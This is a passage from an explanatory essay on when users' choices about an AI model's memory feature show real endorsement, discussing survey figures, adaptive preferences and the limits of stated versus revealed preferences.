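Only about 48% of the real complaints seemed to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a developer would be wrong to train the model to give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that an AI judge often failed to prefer the answer that fixed the problem, choosing it only 34% of the time in one test with real complaints. A developer who relied on that judge might wrongly conclude that the complaints were useless.

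If a user of the memory feature writes "How did you know that?", someone should look at the conversation. The message alone isn't a good reason to train the assistant to remember less, because the user may be impressed.

### Do the conditions ask too much?

Hardly any choice meets all seven conditions completely, since nobody understands a product fully and every refusal takes some effort. Developers can still learn from imperfect choices, because each condition is a matter of degree and a failure matters only to the extent that it leads people to accept things they don't want. A restaurant regular who knows the whole menu and orders the fish again easily meets the conditions well enough. So does a user who finds the memory setting, turns it on and keeps it on for a year.

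How much evidence a company needs also depends on what it plans to do. It needs little to keep memory as an option, since people who dislike it can leave it off, but much more to turn memory on by default for people who discuss their health with the assistant.

### Could developers use the conditions to overrule users?

A developer who disapproves of what users choose could probably always find a condition for endorsement that the choice doesn't meet. A company might dismiss the 80 people who turned memory off as misinformed, or remove a companion feature that people love because it regards their attachment as a habit.

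The conditions don't justify this, because they concern how much a choice reveals. A company can doubt that a choice reveals much and still respect it. The finding that half of users want memory gives the company a reason to ask users, but doesn't entitle it to turn memory off for everyone. Leaving memory on wouldn't be neutral either, because the company chose to turn it on.

Companies can also guard against misusing the conditions by choosing their tests before they see the results. They can apply the same tests to refusals as well as acceptances, since people can refuse because of a misunderstanding, as some may have with Apple's tracking prompt. Beshears and colleagues suggest a rule for governments that would also suit developers. A government should advise people only when several different measures of what they want agree, and leave them free to ignore the advice. When the measures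 conflict, it should stay out of the decision.

### What if people have only got used to it?

Even a choice that meets all seven conditions may reflect a lack of alternatives in the past. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form when they adjust what they want to what they can get. If for years every good assistant remembered its users' chats, people who once objected might stop minding, and might choose memory even when a company later offered them a free and clear choice.

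Adaptation is hard to distinguish from learning, because both can make people happier with a product over time. In the search experiment, 66% of those who actively chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, which suggests learning. But 57% said they had got used to it, which could mean they had learned how to use it or had stopped noticing its faults.

To check for adaptation, the company could give some long-term users an equally good assistant without memory for two months and then let them choose between the two. If many chose the assistant without memory, they had probably accepted memory partly because they lacked alternatives. If most went back to memory, adaptation would be a less likely explanation, although the test would miss anyone who had adapted so thoroughly that the alternative no longer appealed to them.

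Critics should use this argument carefully because everyone's tastes depend partly on what they have had a chance to try. A critic who treated every contented user as resigned could dismiss any evidence that people liked something.

### The best reply from defenders of revealed preference

Defenders of revealed preference can point out that what people say is often a poor guide too. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. People also leave things out of their instructions. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but hadn't thought to mention.

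When people choose inconsistently, relying on their statements instead may not help developers. In the lottery experiment, people with more of the common inconsistencies were harder to predict, whether from their choices or from their written instructions, and the effect was stronger for the instructions.

The defenders' best reply is that most of the tests of the memory feature also relied on users' choices. The company arrived at 50% by watching what users chose when it changed the options and let them gain experience, not by asking experts what users ought to want. On this view, the 92% figure was misleading because the choice was badly designed, and the remedy is to design better choices.

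This reply is largely right, but choices alone can't show whether the 920 users knew that memory was on, so the company still needed a survey. The company also needs a way to decide which choice counts when someone makes two different ones. Support for memory rose only from 46% to 50% after the trial, but about 23% of users changed their minds one way or the other. For a feature that people can turn off at any time, the later choice is probably the better guide, because they made it after trying memory.
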